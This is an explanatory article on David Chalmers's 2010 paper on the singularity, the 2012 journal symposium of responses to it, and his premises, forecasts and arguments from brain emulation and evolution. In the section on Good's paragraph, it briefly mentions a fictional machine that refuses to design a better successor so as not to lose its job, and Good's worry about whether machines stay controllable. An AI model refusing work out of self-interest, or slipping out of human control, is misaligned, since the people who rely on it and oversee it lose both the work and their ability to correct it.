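# David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity and the Journal of Consciousness Studies symposium

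## I. J. Good's argument and the origin of Chalmers's paper

David Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) is a long article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* about what would happen if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers, a philosopher then at the Australian National University and known mainly for his work on consciousness, examines an old conjecture that such machines would design more intelligent machines, which would do the same, and that before long the most intelligent systems would far surpass any human. Writers on the subject call this an intelligence explosion, or a singularity. Chalmers puts the conjecture as an argument with numbered premises and defends each one. He then asks how people might influence the way this happens, and whether a person could survive having their mind transferred to a computer. In 2012 the journal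 published 26 commentaries by philosophers, AI researchers and others, and Chalmers answered them.

Chalmers credited the basic argument to the statistician Irving John Good, who had published it 45 years earlier.

### Good's paragraph

Good worked at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which came out in volume 6 of the series *Advances in Computers*. Most of its fifty-odd pages deal with how a brain, or an artificial neural network, might store meanings and recall them. The argument for an explosion takes up one paragraph near the start:

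1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows easily from the definition, because a machine that far surpasses people at everything intellectual must far surpass them at designing machines. One harder question is whether anybody will build such a machine. Good thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost, but he gave no calculation to support the doubling.

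The other is the jump from "could design" in step 3 to "there would be" in step 4. Chalmers fills it in by arguing that a machine better than people at designing machines can design one more intelligent than the best that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and similar reasoning applies to its successor. The sequence continues only if, in his words, "every machine in turn does what it is capable of". Good had considered one possible exception, mentioning a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

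Good had been making the argument for years, and cited his own publications of 1951, 1959 and 1962 for it. The 1962 version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes in more detail how the first such machine might come about. Good reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at many times the expense they could probably match a human baby, and for a small percentage more a baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely. He guessed that the date would be 1978, but by 1965 he claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century.

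Chalmers quotes Good's paragraph but puts a full stop after the claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make. Good's sentence continues with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. A Gizmodo article on superintelligent machines describes this second half as frequently omitted, and Uziel Awret, who edited the commentaries, also left it out when he quoted the passage in his introduction to them.

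The missing clause doesn't affect the argument for an explosion, since Good attached the condition to his remark about the last invention and not to any of the four steps. But without it he sounds far more confident of a good outcome than he was. He opened the 1965 paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, but when he tried to estimate the value of one, he wrote that "the sign is uncertain". He thought that the human race might become redundant. In a passage from *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had already named utopia and human extermination as the two possible results, and had concluded that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Chalmers discusses the problem of control later in his paper, in his own terms.

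### The speed explosion

Good's four steps do not require the machines to get faster. A second argument, which Chalmers calls the speed explosion, starts from the premise that computer speed doubles at regular intervals, say every two years. Once machines with human-level intelligence design the processors, faster processors make the designers faster, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

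Chalmers traces this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, although the mechanism in Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is a little different. His machines multiply. Let $c$ be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with $c=1$ at the start; let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start; and let $R$ be the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then

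$$\frac{dc}{dt}=Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt}=Ac.$$

The first equation says that money buys scientists, and buys more of them as computing gets cheaper. The second makes the rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff set $A$ so that a community of constant size would double $x$ every four years. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt}=\frac{A(c^2-1)}{2}+R,$$

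and because growth depends on the square of $c$, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive $R$. With $R=1$, which means spending enough in a year to match the whole human community at starting prices, Solomonoff gives 4.62 years. With a hundredth of that spending he gives 21.51. (Solving his equation yields about 4.5 and 21.4, so the printed figures are slightly high.) He did not believe in the infinity. When infinities like this occur in science, he wrote, they usually mean that the equations stop being valid near that point, and he singled out the assumption that computing would go on getting exponentially cheaper.

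Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI on the early web, gave the better-known version in 1996. In it, AI doubles in speed two years after reaching human equivalence, again a year later, then after six months, three months, and so on to a singularity. The economist Robin Hanson, later one of the 26 commentators, quoted a version of this on a mailing list that November. In his reply, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* (1996), he objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the machines experience them. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He wrote that the passage illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible scenario, since nothing justified the doubling time continuing forever and the scenario ignored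 increases in intelligence as opposed to speed. He later declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier obsolete.

Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent. Each generation of machines could be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to develop, or machines could become a thousand times faster without having any thoughts that a human couldn't have had given enough time. In his argument, Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence.

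Increases in speed and intelligence work powerfully together. Chalmers supposes that a machine can produce a successor in two subjective years, and that each successor is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first machine runs at human speed, so its design work takes two ordinary years. Its successor needs one year, and the next needs six months. After $n$ generations, $4(1-2^{-n})$ years have passed, speed has risen by a factor of $2^n$, and intelligence by a factor of $1.1^n$.

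| Generations | Years elapsed | Speed | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4 times | 1.21 times |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 times | 1.33 times |
| 5 | 3.88 | 32 times | 1.61 times |
| 10 | 3.996 | 1,024 times | 2.59 times |

The elapsed time stays under four years no matter how many generations pass. So on these assumptions, infinitely many generations fit within four years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

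Chalmers notes that relativity and quantum mechanics, if they are right, prevent the doubling from continuing indefinitely, and that finite energy would do the same even in a classical universe. The fiftieth generation would already have to arrive about a tenth of a microsecond after the forty-ninth. Light travels only some 34 metres in that time, and no machine can design and build another so quickly.

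He does not think the limit helps the sceptic, because human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows. His own example supports this. Suppose that speed stops rising after ten doublings. Each later generation then takes two years divided by 1,024, or about 17 hours. At 10% a generation, intelligence would pass a thousand times its starting level roughly 45 days after speed stopped rising. This assumes that the gain stays at 10% and that there is some scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something, and neither assumption is obvious.

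### Three senses of "singularity"

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used the word in a related way in 1958, when he described a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which The Decoder reproduces, Vinge judged that von Neumann still had normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the word.

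By then people used the word "singularity" for several things, and Chalmers distinguishes three senses. In the loose sense, a singularity is any phenomenon in which ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity, as in the four-year example. The moderate sense, which he calls the core one, is an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, with or without a speed explosion or a divergence to infinity. Chalmers uses the word only in this core sense. This lets him set aside arguments about hardware trends and infinite limits and defend the weaker claim that machines will come to far exceed human intelligence, with each generation building the next.

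### From Hofstadter's laboratory to the special issues

Chalmers describes how he became interested in the subject in his reply to the commentators, *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He began thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. The idea felt like his own, though he suspects that others had influenced him, and he had certainly come across Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which discusses it. In 1996 he argued that an intelligence explosion was possible on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, in a discussion with the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Douglas Lenat. A year later, on Yudkowsky's website, he found the word "singularity" and the idea of combining intelligence and speed explosions. He was fascinated by the thought that all of human history might converge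 on a single point. He took this convergence to be essential to a singularity and has been "a little disappointed" to see it recede from later discussions, though the core sense he chose for the term also leaves it out.

Chalmers's paper grew out of an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. The independent Singularity Institute, where one of the commentators worked, had organised many of the earlier workshops on the subject. Most of the discussion had taken place outside universities, though a few academics such as Moravec, Hofstadter, Hanson and Nick Bostrom had contributed. Chalmers wanted to make the discussion more rigorous and bring it to philosophers and scientists. He gave the talk at several universities, including Oxford, where he lectured on 10 May 2010 under the paper's eventual title.

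One of these talks was a plenary lecture at the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. In his *Introduction* (2012) to the commentaries, Awret recalls that he and Chalmers discussed it at one of the conference's "end of consciousness" parties and agreed that it would suit a special issue of the journal. The plan was to collect responses from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers, futurists, biologists and others, and have Chalmers reply.

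The article appeared in volume 17, numbers 9–10, pages 7 to 65. Awret then received enough commentaries, some invited and some submitted, to fill two issues. The first was volume 19, numbers 1–2, in early 2012, and he announced the second for later that year. Chalmers's reply appeared in volume 19, number 7, pages 141 to 167.

Awret wrote his introduction before the second issue existed, so his division of the commentaries between the two issues may differ from what the journal printed. He assigned fourteen to the first issue, including those by Daniel Dennett, Hanson and Drew McDermott, and ten to the second, including those by Kurzweil, Jesse Prinz and Murray Shanahan. Chalmers counts 26 in his reply, and the two missing from Awret's 24 are by Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart.

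Russell Blackford and Damien Broderick later included the paper's part on uploading in their collection *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), under the title *Mind Uploading: A Philosophical Analysis*. Susan Schneider reprinted the article in the second edition of *Science Fiction and Philosophy* (2016). Awret's edited volume for Imprint Academic, *The Singularity: Could Artificial Intelligence Really Out-Think Us?* (2016), also includes it (pp. 12–88).

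## Chalmers's three-premise version of the argument

The argument needs three labels. In Chalmers's usage, *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His first statement of the argument has only two premises: there will be AI+, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++. The second is Good's idea. The first needs support of its own, so Chalmers splits it in two, and he adds qualifications about time and about what might intervene:

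1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

He calls the premises the equivalence, extension and amplification premises, and argues for each separately. A defeater, roughly, is something that stops people or machines from using an ability they have. Let $D$ be the claim that a defeater occurs somewhere along the way, and let $A$, $A^{+}$ and $A^{++}$ be the claims that there will be AI, AI+ and AI++. Leaving out the dates, the argument is

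$$\neg D \to A, \qquad (A \wedge \neg D) \to A^{+}, \qquad (A^{+} \wedge \neg D) \to A^{++}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \neg D \to A^{++}.$$

If no defeater occurs, the first premise implies that there will be AI, the second that AI will lead to AI+, and the third that AI+ will lead to AI++. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the three intervals, which Chalmers again treats as "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so. He thought it reasonable to expect each of the later steps within years, but chose decades to be more cautious. These time frames are outer limits, so they don't imply that AI++ will not come within the lifetime of anyone now alive, as Jesse Prinz took them to in his commentary. Chalmers himself put the probability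 of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and a child born in the year his paper came out would turn 90 in 2100.

### Intelligence as behaviour

Two philosophers had given reasons to doubt that intelligent-looking output is enough for intelligence. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who understands no Chinese but follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese, with answers that could pass for a native speaker's. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks it up. If they are right, an exact emulation of a human brain might have no mind, and a sceptic could deny that it is AI.

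Chalmers thinks these objections fail, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He stipulates that, for this purpose, intelligence consists wholly in behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means the physical outputs a system produces. On this definition Block's machine counts as intelligent. Searle and Block could accept the whole argument and still hold that the resulting AI++ might understand nothing.

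Defining intelligence by outputs does not weaken the argument for an explosion, because Good's mechanism only requires each machine to output a workable design for a better one, whether or not it understands the design. Chalmers defends the definition by arguing that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if they were not conscious or truly intelligent. The definition leaves out consciousness, which matters a great deal to a person who hopes to survive as a computer program, and Chalmers discusses it separately when he reaches uploading. The definition also does not answer the objection to premise 1 that a machine could never *behave* as intelligently as a person.

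### How the argument differs from Good's

Good starts from a machine that can "far surpass" every human at every intellectual activity. On Chalmers's scale such a machine is well past AI+ and may be close to AI++, where Chalmers's argument ends. Good's paragraph doesn't argue for the steps leading to such a machine. Chalmers covers them with his first two premises, and he lets the explosion start much lower, from a machine only slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He therefore has to show that a slight advantage in intelligence is enough to make a machine a better designer, which Good could take for granted.

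Good had a rough equivalent of premise 2, but he offered it in passing, in reply to B. V. Bowden. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that double the money might buy an ultraintelligent one. Chalmers makes the step from human level to beyond it a premise with its own supporting argument, and Bowden's point about cost has no bearing on whether that premise is true.

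Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, whereas Chalmers claims only that one will follow if no defeater occurs. Good's paragraph moves from what "could" happen to what "would" happen, and Chalmers makes that step depend on a condition that may not be met.

The dates changed most. Chalmers reports Good's forecast as 2000 and lists it with Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence, Yudkowsky's singularity by 2021 and Kurzweil's human-level AI by 2030. He distrusted the methods behind some of these forecasts. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide because the main bottleneck was software, and he wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. His impression was that most neuroscientists found the estimates for emulating a whole brain too optimistic. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within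 three decades.

Allowing centuries makes the premises easier to defend. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing AI is a long way from human level. Chalmers answered that this may count against a forecast of years, perhaps even of decades, but hardly against one of centuries. He gave a similar answer to the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who thought the brain might be too complex to emulate. But the long deadline also makes the claim very hard to refute by waiting, because no one now alive will see it pass. Good's forecast, by contrast, had failed by the end of 2000.

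### What a sceptic has to deny

Chalmers numbers his premises so that readers can see exactly what an opponent must deny and what that denial commits the opponent to. For instance, someone who rejects premise 1 on the grounds that the brain is not a machine must defend that claim about biology. Chalmers says that his arguments are not knockdown, and he also puts a burden on believers, who must make the case that nothing will block the explosion at any stage.

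In his reply, Chalmers judged that the method had partly worked. He counted seven wholehearted sceptics among the commentators, three of whom addressed the arguments in detail. Plotnitsky attacked the support for premise 1, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott attacked premise 3. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful mathematical class, and concluded that one of the premises must be false, though his main argument does not identify which one.

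Chalmers thought that the other four (Aleksander, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn) had expressed doubts without really engaging the argument. Greenfield worried that AI would lack understanding, Heylighen that it would lack a body, and Nunn that it would lack a culture, each of which they considered crucial to human intelligence. Chalmers replied by adding the missing element to the premises. If intelligence is defined as understanding, for example, the argument becomes that people can create a system with human-level understanding, then one with more, and that this system can create others with more still. A sceptic would still have to say which of these steps fails.

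This is a little unfair to two of them, Greenfield and Heylighen. On the reading of Awret, who summarised the same commentaries for the journal, Greenfield denied both that the brain is a machine and that people will be able to emulate it, and Heylighen seemed to deny the same claims. These are steps in Chalmers's main argument for premise 1, so the numbered form did let a reader locate their disagreement, even where they had not set it out in Chalmers's terms.

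### Whether "absent defeaters" makes the conclusion trivial

An obvious objection is that the qualifier "absent defeaters" may make the prediction empty, since almost anything will happen if nothing stops it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard the argument as a talk, and in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies he took the phrase to mean "absent anything that may get in the way". He also complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, but the published paper defines all three.

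Chalmers also defines "defeater" narrowly, as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. Nuclear war or a decision to ban the research could be a defeater. He points out that if he had defined a defeater as anything that would prevent a singularity, the conclusion would be nearly trivial.

Under the narrower definition, several possible worlds have no defeaters and no AI++. In one, human intelligence is already near the highest level possible. In another, people can build AI but cannot improve on it. In a third, each generation gains half as much intelligence as the one before, and the total levels off well short of AI++. People in these worlds lack the capacity to create AI++, rather than having it and failing to use it. The conclusion is false there, so it does rule something out.

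The argument takes this form because of how Chalmers defines a capacity. Someone with the capacity to do something will do it if they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Almost by definition, then, capacities get used absent defeaters. The substance of the conclusion is therefore a claim about capacities, namely that people can build AI and that a chain of successors, each able to build the next, leads from there to AI++.

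The definition is weakest on resources. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry between circumstances that stop a system from using a capacity and circumstances that mean it never had one. He says resource limits could fall on either side, but that this won't matter much for his purposes. It does matter to a sceptic who thinks each generation of machines will cost so much more than the last that money and energy will run out before AI++. If the shortage means that the machines lack the capacity to build a successor, premise 3 is false. If the shortage is a defeater, it doesn't refute premise 3, and the conclusion holds even though superintelligence never arrives. Chalmers later lists resource limitations among the defeaters, so this sceptic can accept every premise and still expect no explosion.

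As Prinz says, the qualified conclusion is a substantive claim, but the likelihood of AI++ then depends on the likelihood of defeaters. The argument's four lines include no estimate of that likelihood.

### Hanson's charge that the conclusion is too weak

According to Awret, Robin Hanson agreed with all three premises but thought the conclusion hardly worth arguing for, because intelligence is growing anyway. IQ scores in rich countries had been rising by about three points a decade for roughly a century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and machines were improving faster than people. For many mental tasks, Hanson argued, humanity is already as far beyond its ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago as they were beyond a mouse. He meant the abilities of a whole civilisation rather than those of an isolated individual, since curing diseases or ending poverty would depend on the former.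 In his view, if the trends continue, a few centuries will bring superintelligence without any special argument about machines that design machines.

Chalmers replied that this ignores the time limit. Three points a decade is 90 points in 300 years, which at best brings people to the level of AI+. He had defined "human level" by current human standards, so the bar does not rise as people improve. If one standard deviation is 15 points, a gain of 90 points is six standard deviations. If scores followed the bell curve that far out, about one person in a billion would now score 190, so the average person in 300 years would match the few highest scorers alive today. That is roughly where AI+ begins, and it is far short of the gap between a human and a mouse.

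Chalmers conceded that economic and cultural growth may be more powerful than the Flynn effect. But by Hanson's own account, the last increase comparable to the gap between mice and humans took about 100,000 years, and Chalmers said that Hanson gave no argument for expecting another within centuries. Hanson did offer some support, noting that the population of foragers doubled about every hundred thousand years, the population of farmers about every thousand, and the industrial economy about every fifteen. Another jump in growth rate of similar size would mean doubling every few months, and he expected one, if it came at all, to start within a century or so. This is an extrapolation from two earlier jumps, with no account of what would cause the third.

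Hanson had proposed a cause for such a speed-up in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that the speed-up needs an unprecedented tool, and that machine intelligence of at least human level "would do nicely". In a later blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he wrote that once factories can make substitutes for almost all human workers, the economy might double every month or so. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

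So the fast version of Hanson's trend depends on premise 1, or something close to it, and can't fully replace Chalmers's argument. It does bypass premises 2 and 3, because in Hanson's account the growth comes from making very large numbers of machine workers, none of which has to be more intelligent than a person or able to design something that is. This is an alternative to Good's mechanism, but it leads to a more capable civilisation and not necessarily to any single system that would count as AI++.

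### Tipler's argument from cosmology

The physicist Frank Tipler used none of the three premises. Tipler (2012), in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, claims that the known laws of physics guarantee that the singularity will happen. Chalmers reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. If the universe expanded forever, its black holes would evaporate, and this would violate unitarity, a basic principle of quantum mechanics. So the universe must end in collapse.
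2. A collapse would contradict the second law of thermodynamics unless the universe had no event horizons (boundaries from beyond which no signal can arrive).
3. Avoiding event horizons takes a spatially closed universe and an infinite series of "Kasner crushings", which are episodes of lopsided contraction.
4. No unintelligent process could produce that series, and no carbon-based life could survive so close to the end.
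5. So physics requires artificial intelligence, and therefore a singularity.

Chalmers said that he lacked the expertise to assess the physics, but expected most physicists to question several of Tipler's claims, including that evaporating black holes violate unitarity and that the universe must collapse. He also made two objections to the argument's last steps, neither of which depends on the physics. First, intelligence that was neither artificial nor carbon-based would presumably do the job just as well. Second, Tipler had not shown that the job needs more than human-level intelligence, or even that much. At most, the argument shows that the laws of physics require intelligence not based on carbon. Chalmers called that a strong conclusion in its own right, but it does not establish that there will be an intelligence explosion.

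His second objection depends on what "singularity" means. Tipler (2009), *But We Shall All Be Changed*, uses the word for the day people create a human-level AI. If Tipler meant the same thing in 2012, the objection does not refute him, but then he was arguing for something like Chalmers's premise 1, not for AI++. But Awret read him as saying that only an intelligence explosion could provide the cooling that a contracting universe needs, and on that reading the objection applies in full.

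Tipler's argument also allows for no defeaters, because neither a war nor a ban could prevent a singularity that the laws of physics require. In his abstract, Tipler asks who can be against us if the laws of physics are for us. But he derives this requirement from the end of the universe, so his argument doesn't show that a singularity will happen within a few centuries. He based his 2009 forecast that he would live to see human-level AI on separate calculations, his own and Kurzweil's.

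## Will there be human-level AI? The arguments from brain emulation and evolution

Chalmers's second and third premises start from an intelligent machine that already exists. His equivalence premise is that people, starting from present technology, will build one within centuries, absent defeaters. He gives two arguments for it. One relies on the possibility of copying the human brain, and the other on the fact that evolution produced that brain without any foresight. He doesn't claim to know which route engineers will take. He lists emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming, and doubts only direct programming.

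### The emulation argument

Chalmers gives the first argument in four lines:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine, in this sense, is a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Following a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, he uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Step 3 then follows almost immediately, because he has stipulated that intelligence consists in behaviour. A system that behaves roughly as a human does is therefore roughly as intelligent as a human, even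 if it does not behave like any particular person.

Chalmers offers two reasons to accept step 2, the riskiest step. He argues that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and so can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. He also argues that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. But the claim about physics doesn't establish when emulation will be possible. Tracking every particle in a brain would take an impractical amount of computing, so emulation within centuries depends on a coarser simulation being good enough.

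Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) can be used to estimate how much computing power a coarser emulation would need. It gives figures for several ways of simulating a neuron, in FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). (Carl Shulman worked at the Singularity Institute; Bostrom is the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 report.) The paper uses these figures for another purpose, but multiplying them by the roughly $10^{11}$ neurons in a human brain gives the power needed to run an emulation at normal speed. The last column compares this with Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when they wrote, at $10^{16}$ FLOPS.

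| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for a human brain | K computers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1,000 | $10^{14}$ | 0.01 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | $1.2\times10^{17}$ | 12 |
| Each neuron split into many compartments | 1.2 to 12 billion | $1.2\times10^{20}$ to $1.2\times10^{21}$ | 12,000 to 120,000 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ordinary computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years. At that pace, they would be able to run even the most detailed model in the table about 30 years after the K computer. So raw computing power doesn't look like the main obstacle to emulation. Learning which details of a neuron matter, and how billions of neurons connect, looks much harder.

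### Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus

Before Chalmers's paper, several critics had argued that no computer could do what a brain does. In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas based his argument on Gödel's theorem, which states that any consistent system of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Lucas thought that people can see that such a statement is true even though the system cannot prove it, and concluded that people are more sophisticated than any machine. The physicist Roger Penrose also used Gödel's theorem to argue in 1994 that no computation can emulate human thought. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had reached a similar conclusion in 1972, arguing that the brain does not work by following rules for manipulating symbols.

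Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a classical computer, or even a computational system. Penrose believes that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can capture, but he regards it as a mechanical system. If he is right, engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same processes. Dreyfus allows that the brain may be mechanical and work by "subsymbolic" processes, such as those in a network of simple connected units. People can build networks of that kind too. Chalmers gave the same answer in 2012 to Selmer Bringsjord, who holds that people exceed what an ordinary computer can compute.

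This reply works well against Dreyfus, but using it against Penrose undercuts part of the support for step 2. If the brain depends on processes that no algorithm captures, a computer cannot simulate its physics as closely as one likes, and people would have to build a device that uses those processes directly. It is hard to judge whether they could do so within centuries, since nobody has shown that the brain uses such processes.

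The reply has little force against Lucas, whose claim, as Chalmers reports it, covers every machine. To answer Lucas, Chalmers relies on work done elsewhere, chiefly his commentary on Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind*. He describes the commentary on an undated page of his website, *papers on AI and computation*, where he calls Penrose's use of Gödel's theorem "ultimately unsuccessful" but credits Penrose with a novel argument that many commentators had overlooked.

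One could also deny step 1 by holding that nonphysical processes help to control the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but the objection needs a stronger form, in which something nonphysical changes human behaviour in ways that no artificial system could reproduce. He sees little evidence for that, and even if consciousness does affect behaviour, he sees little reason to think that people could not emulate its effects. He admits that the matter isn't entirely settled.

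### Objections from the commentators

Greenfield, speaking as a neuroscientist, offered what she called "reality checks" in *The Singularity: Commentary on David Chalmers* (2012). By Awret's account, she argued that the brain is non-computational and that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and wisdom. She also granted that replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with artificial ones is coherently imaginable, but thought the scenario meaningless in practice. That last point does little to weaken the emulation argument, which requires simulating a brain but not replacing the cells of a living one.

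Greenfield's point about understanding is more serious. Chalmers answers that understanding can take the place of intelligence in the premises, but this works only if an emulation would really understand. Emulation by definition guarantees only behaviour that looks like understanding. If understanding requires consciousness, as Greenfield holds, Chalmers needs a separate argument that the emulation is conscious.

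In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen objected that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system because it is rooted in rich, constant sensory and motor contact with the outside world. He thought that people could not successfully simulate senses that evolution had refined over hundreds of millions of years. He did expect superhuman intelligence to emerge, but in a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies. Nunn made a related point about culture and context.

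Chalmers replies to both that these things can be built into an AI. Engineers could give it a robotic body and put it among other intelligent systems, or simulate the brain's physical and cultural surroundings along with the brain. He admits that this may take more resources, but says that otherwise "the arguments go through as before".

That seems right for emulation. An emulated brain with a robotic body could learn at the pace of a human child, and real people could supply the culture. It is much less plausible for artificial evolution, where engineers must test enormous numbers of candidates. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that if the candidates were large robots acting in real time, repeating important evolutionary developments might take millions of years. If Heylighen is right that intelligence needs contact with the real world, he has a strong objection to Chalmers's argument from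 evolution but a weak one to the argument from emulation.

Plotnitsky attacked both arguments on grounds of complexity. He denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, which is the general claim behind step 2. Chalmers can afford to lose that claim, since emulation has to match human behaviour only approximately. Plotnitsky's other worry, that the brain may be too complex to emulate before long, concerns time, and Chalmers answered it with a rough schedule:

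- By 2100, people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the ways these change (their plasticity) very well.
- Another century should be more than enough for any remaining structure inside neurons and for the brain's overall architecture.
- A third century would cover the body and its environment.

This puts human-level emulation at about 2300 on what he considered conservative assumptions. He doubted Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that it might be possible within decades. He conceded that his "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were not science, and he gave no calculation for any of the three stages.

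Aleksander claimed that designing a system with greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete cognitive psychology. Chalmers replied that engineers might first emulate a brain by brute force, then experiment on the emulation to find out how it works. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also reach intelligence by a route quite unlike the human one, making knowledge of human psychology irrelevant. Developers trained the large language models of the 2020s without a complete theory of how people think. These models are evidence that designers can produce impressive abilities without the knowledge Aleksander thought necessary, although his claim was about surpassing human intelligence in general.

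### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence to guide it. People are intelligent, so in principle they should be able to get the same result much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar argument since the 1970s and compared it with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anybody built an aeroplane.

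A critic might say that evolution needed something people can't reproduce, such as supernatural help, an enormously complex history or enormous luck. To meet this objection, Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both steps, and counts extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle. This makes step 2 easier to accept, but step 1 now needs more support, because it includes the claim that the evolution of human intelligence was not a fluke.

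Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two readings of the argument. On one, engineers would repeat the process of evolution using genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a program, keep the better ones and vary those again. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing this would take by counting neurons, because most of it would go into testing the candidates, and a proper test probably means simulating each candidate's brain as it develops and learns. They assume that each of the world's $10^{19}$ insects has 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, which gives $10^{24}$ neurons. They raise this to $10^{25}$ to include other animals.

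They calculate that running $10^{25}$ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ FLOPS, depending on how much detail each neuron needs. (Their inputs multiply out to about $10^{34}$ at the low end, so the true range starts somewhat higher.) The K computer fell short of the printed range by 15 to 28 orders of magnitude. If computers improve tenfold every 6.7 years, closing the gap would take between 100 and 190 years. That is still "within centuries", but it assumes that computers keep improving at the same rate throughout.

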